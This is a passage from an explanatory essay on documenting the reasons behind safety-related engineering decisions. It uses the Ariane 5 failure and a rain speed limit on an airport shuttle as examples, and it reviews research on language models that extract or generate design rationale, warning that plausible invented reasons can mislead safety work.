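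The lesson was brief, and managers had not encouraged the designers to continue. Most of their work was adding features to existing software, where old reasons should be most useful, but the company had no collection of past QOC analyses to consult. The first engineers to keep records do not benefit from writing them, so an employer that wants the records will probably have to allow paid time for them.

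Recording the reasons for a decision can take little time. In a training session for the Rome experiment, students took an average of 17 minutes to write a record and 3 minutes to update it after the requirements changed. Records raised the share of correct individual decisions by 22 percentage points. If engineers used every record once, these figures would imply about an hour and a half of writing and updating for each additional correct decision. If they used only one record in 20, it would take about 26 hours. That time could still be worth spending on a decision that prevents an accident, but not on one about the colour of a warning label that is readable either way.

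*Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, by Falessi, Capilla and Cantone, proposes recording only the information that a later task is likely to require. Falessi and others tested this idea in two experiments with 75 master's students. The value of each kind of information, such as assumptions or related requirements, depended on the task. Keeping only the items that students had needed at least half the time cut the records to about half their full length.

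This rule is less suitable for safety because it selects information by how often people need it. Nobody needed the assumption about horizontal speed while Ariane 4 was flying, but it mattered on Ariane 5's first flight. For an autonomous system, it is safer to record every safety-related decision that rests on an assumption about the operating context, even if engineers will rarely look at the record. They can leave out the reasons for other decisions or keep them to a sentence.

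Records also go out of date, and an old record can be worse than none if it reassures engineers about a condition that has changed. Reviewing a record whenever its assumption changes takes less work than rereading every record once a year, but somebody has to notice that the assumption has changed. Everyone on the Ariane 5 project knew that the rocket was new, but nobody connected its flight path to the unprotected variable.

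Software could make that connection for some assumptions. If the Ariane partners had recorded the assumption as "this number stays below 32,767 while the routine runs", a program could have checked it against every new flight path. An assumption such as "pedestrians behave as they do at this airport" is harder to test automatically, so it needs an owner who will watch for changes. The three-minute update in Rome also didn't include new tests, which may take weeks when a safety-critical assumption changes.

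Another objection is that a tidy record may not describe how the decision was made. Dutoit, McCall and colleagues distinguish methods that capture an argument as it occurs, such as IBIS, from methods that reconstruct the reasoning after the decision. They put QOC in the second group, although its inventors wanted designers to build the analysis alongside the product. An engineer who reconstructs a decision already knows which option was chosen, and may unintentionally pick criteria that favour it.

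Engineers may also record a false reason because the real one is awkward. Fischer and colleagues report that Horst Rittel, one of the inventors of IBIS, considered decisions to stop arguing and settle on an answer judgemental and political. A team might choose a supplier because the team's director insisted, then write that the supplier's sensor had the best range. A later engineer could spend months looking for an equally good sensor when any adequate one would do.

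Reconstructed records can still be useful. The document in the experiment by Bratthall and colleagues was written retrospectively, and it helped with one of the two systems. To find the effects of a change, an engineer mainly needs to know that the speed limit depends on the camera's range. That dependence may be real even if the team discovered it after choosing the limit. The record should include the date it was reconstructed and separate what the original team knew from what others found out later.

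### Recovering reasons with language models

Language models could reduce the work of writing down reasons and recover some that engineers never put in one place. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 code changes in five open-source Java projects. No single type of document consistently contained all the reasons for a change. In one case, the developers wrote in the note attached to the change that they were dropping support for a network feature. A reader had to find the related issue reports to learn that the feature could trigger a crash on Android and which workarounds the developers had considered.

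Their program, Argus, uses a language model to find and summarise sentences that express a change's goal, the need for it or the alternatives. On 50 changes not used to develop it, Argus found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were relevant. Twelve Java programmers said the summaries were useful for understanding unfamiliar changes, although this was their opinion and not a measurement of better work.

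The 93.2% applies only to recorded reasons. If the shuttle's engineers had agreed on the wet-weather speed limit in a conversation and kept no notes, Argus could not find their reasons.

*Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* (2025) describes several errors ChatGPT made when separating decisions from reasons. It sometimes returned a whole sentence as both the decision and the reason, and sometimes failed to extract the reason. Some of the 527 pairs it produced made no sense or contained irrelevant text.

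The model also sometimes generated a statement that a sentence contained no reason, which made the output hard to process. The researchers therefore added an instruction that every sentence expressed both a decision and a reason. This matched how they had classified their own data. On ordinary project documents, the same instruction would be dangerous because it would make the model more likely to invent a reason where none existed.

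Other researchers ask models to generate reasons rather than find them. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models 100 software design problems from online discussions and the decisions people had made. They compared the models' arguments with those of the human experts in the discussions. They tried three methods: a direct request, instructions to weigh advantages and disadvantages step by step, and a group of five cooperating agents. The table gives averages for the five models.

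| Method | Arguments for 100 decisions | Also given by the experts | Correct, but not given by the experts | Uncertain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 455 | 124 | 295 | 22 | 14 |
| Step by step | 577 | 135 | 402 | 26 | 13 |
| Five agents | 531 | 142 | 360 | 22 | 8 |

The models reproduced between 63% and 72% of the experts' arguments. One misleading answer stated that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, but it left out the overhead of passing data between them. The step-by-step method included this overhead and produced a more accurate conclusion.

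These models included GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, so current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But for a safety case, the fourth column is more worrying than the last. Zhou and colleagues classify those arguments as helpful, which is reasonable for an architect who wants ideas. But if an engineer wants to know why a team made a decision, a correct argument that the team never considered is a wrong answer. Some of these arguments may have been among the experts' unstated reasons, but a reader can't tell which. A more capable model might make the problem harder to notice because its invented reasons would be more convincing.

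### Why a plausible reason can be dangerous

Suppose no record explains why the airport shuttle is limited to 25 km/h in rain, and the engineers who based the limit on the camera's 20 m range have left. A new engineer asks a language model to explain the limit, and it answers that vehicles take longer to stop on wet roads. This is true and would be a good reason for a speed limit, but it isn't the reason the engineers used.

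The airport then fits better tyres that brake as well in the wet as the old ones did in the dry. The engineer concludes that the reason for the limit no longer applies and raises it to 40 km/h. The shuttle now needs 21 m to stop from that speed in the wet, as it does on a dry road. If the camera detects a pedestrian at 20 m, the shuttle will still be moving at about 10 km/h when it reaches them.

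The model's answer was harmful because it led the engineer to focus on the tyres instead of the camera. With no answer, the engineer would have known that the reason was missing and might have tested the whole shuttle in the rain before changing anything. An invented reason can therefore keep engineers from noticing that the records are incomplete.

A safety argument can also become circular. If a model infers from the 25 km/h limit that engineers must have shown this speed to be safe, and a colleague copies the inference into the safety case, the limit is being used as evidence that it is safe. An assessor might see a complete chain from requirement to justification even though the chain contains no test.

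Models are still useful for finding old documents and suggesting what to test. A program that extracts a reason should link it to the original sentence, so that an engineer can check the wording, the date and the version of the system. If a model generates a reason without such a source, the engineer should record it as a hypothesis. If the engineer then tests the camera in the rain and finds that its range falls to 20 m, the result can support the safety case, even though nobody can prove that this was the original reason.

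### When engineers can reuse a decision

Engineers can justify reusing a safety-related decision when they know which assumptions it depends on, have checked that those assumptions hold in the new operating context, and can still examine the evidence behind it. The decision to leave the Ariane conversion unprotected depended on the number staying below 32,767 while the alignment routine ran. Checking this assumption against Ariane 5's flight path would have shown that it was false. Ariane 4's successful flights couldn't replace that check, just as kilometres driven on dry roads provide no evidence about how a vehicle handles snow.

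Engineers don't always have to reject an old design that fails a check. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off, which would have prevented this failure without predicting the rocket's horizontal speed. In terms of the consistency condition, the engineers would have removed a task the rocket no longer needed instead of adding the ability to perform it safely.

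An assumption can seem sound even when the evidence for it is missing. Suppose a second airport buys the same shuttle and has the record of the wet-weather limit, but the original camera test results have been lost. The engineers can't tell whether the 20 m range applied to a person in dark clothing, or whether the camera ran the same software. They can reuse the question and the calculation, but they need to repeat the tests before claiming that 25 km/h is safe.

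If the camera detects a person in dark clothing from only 12 m away in the new rain tests, the stopping-distance formula gives a speed limit of about 22 km/h with the original tyres. The second airport would then have to run its shuttle more slowly or improve the camera, and the first airport would have a reason to review its own limit.
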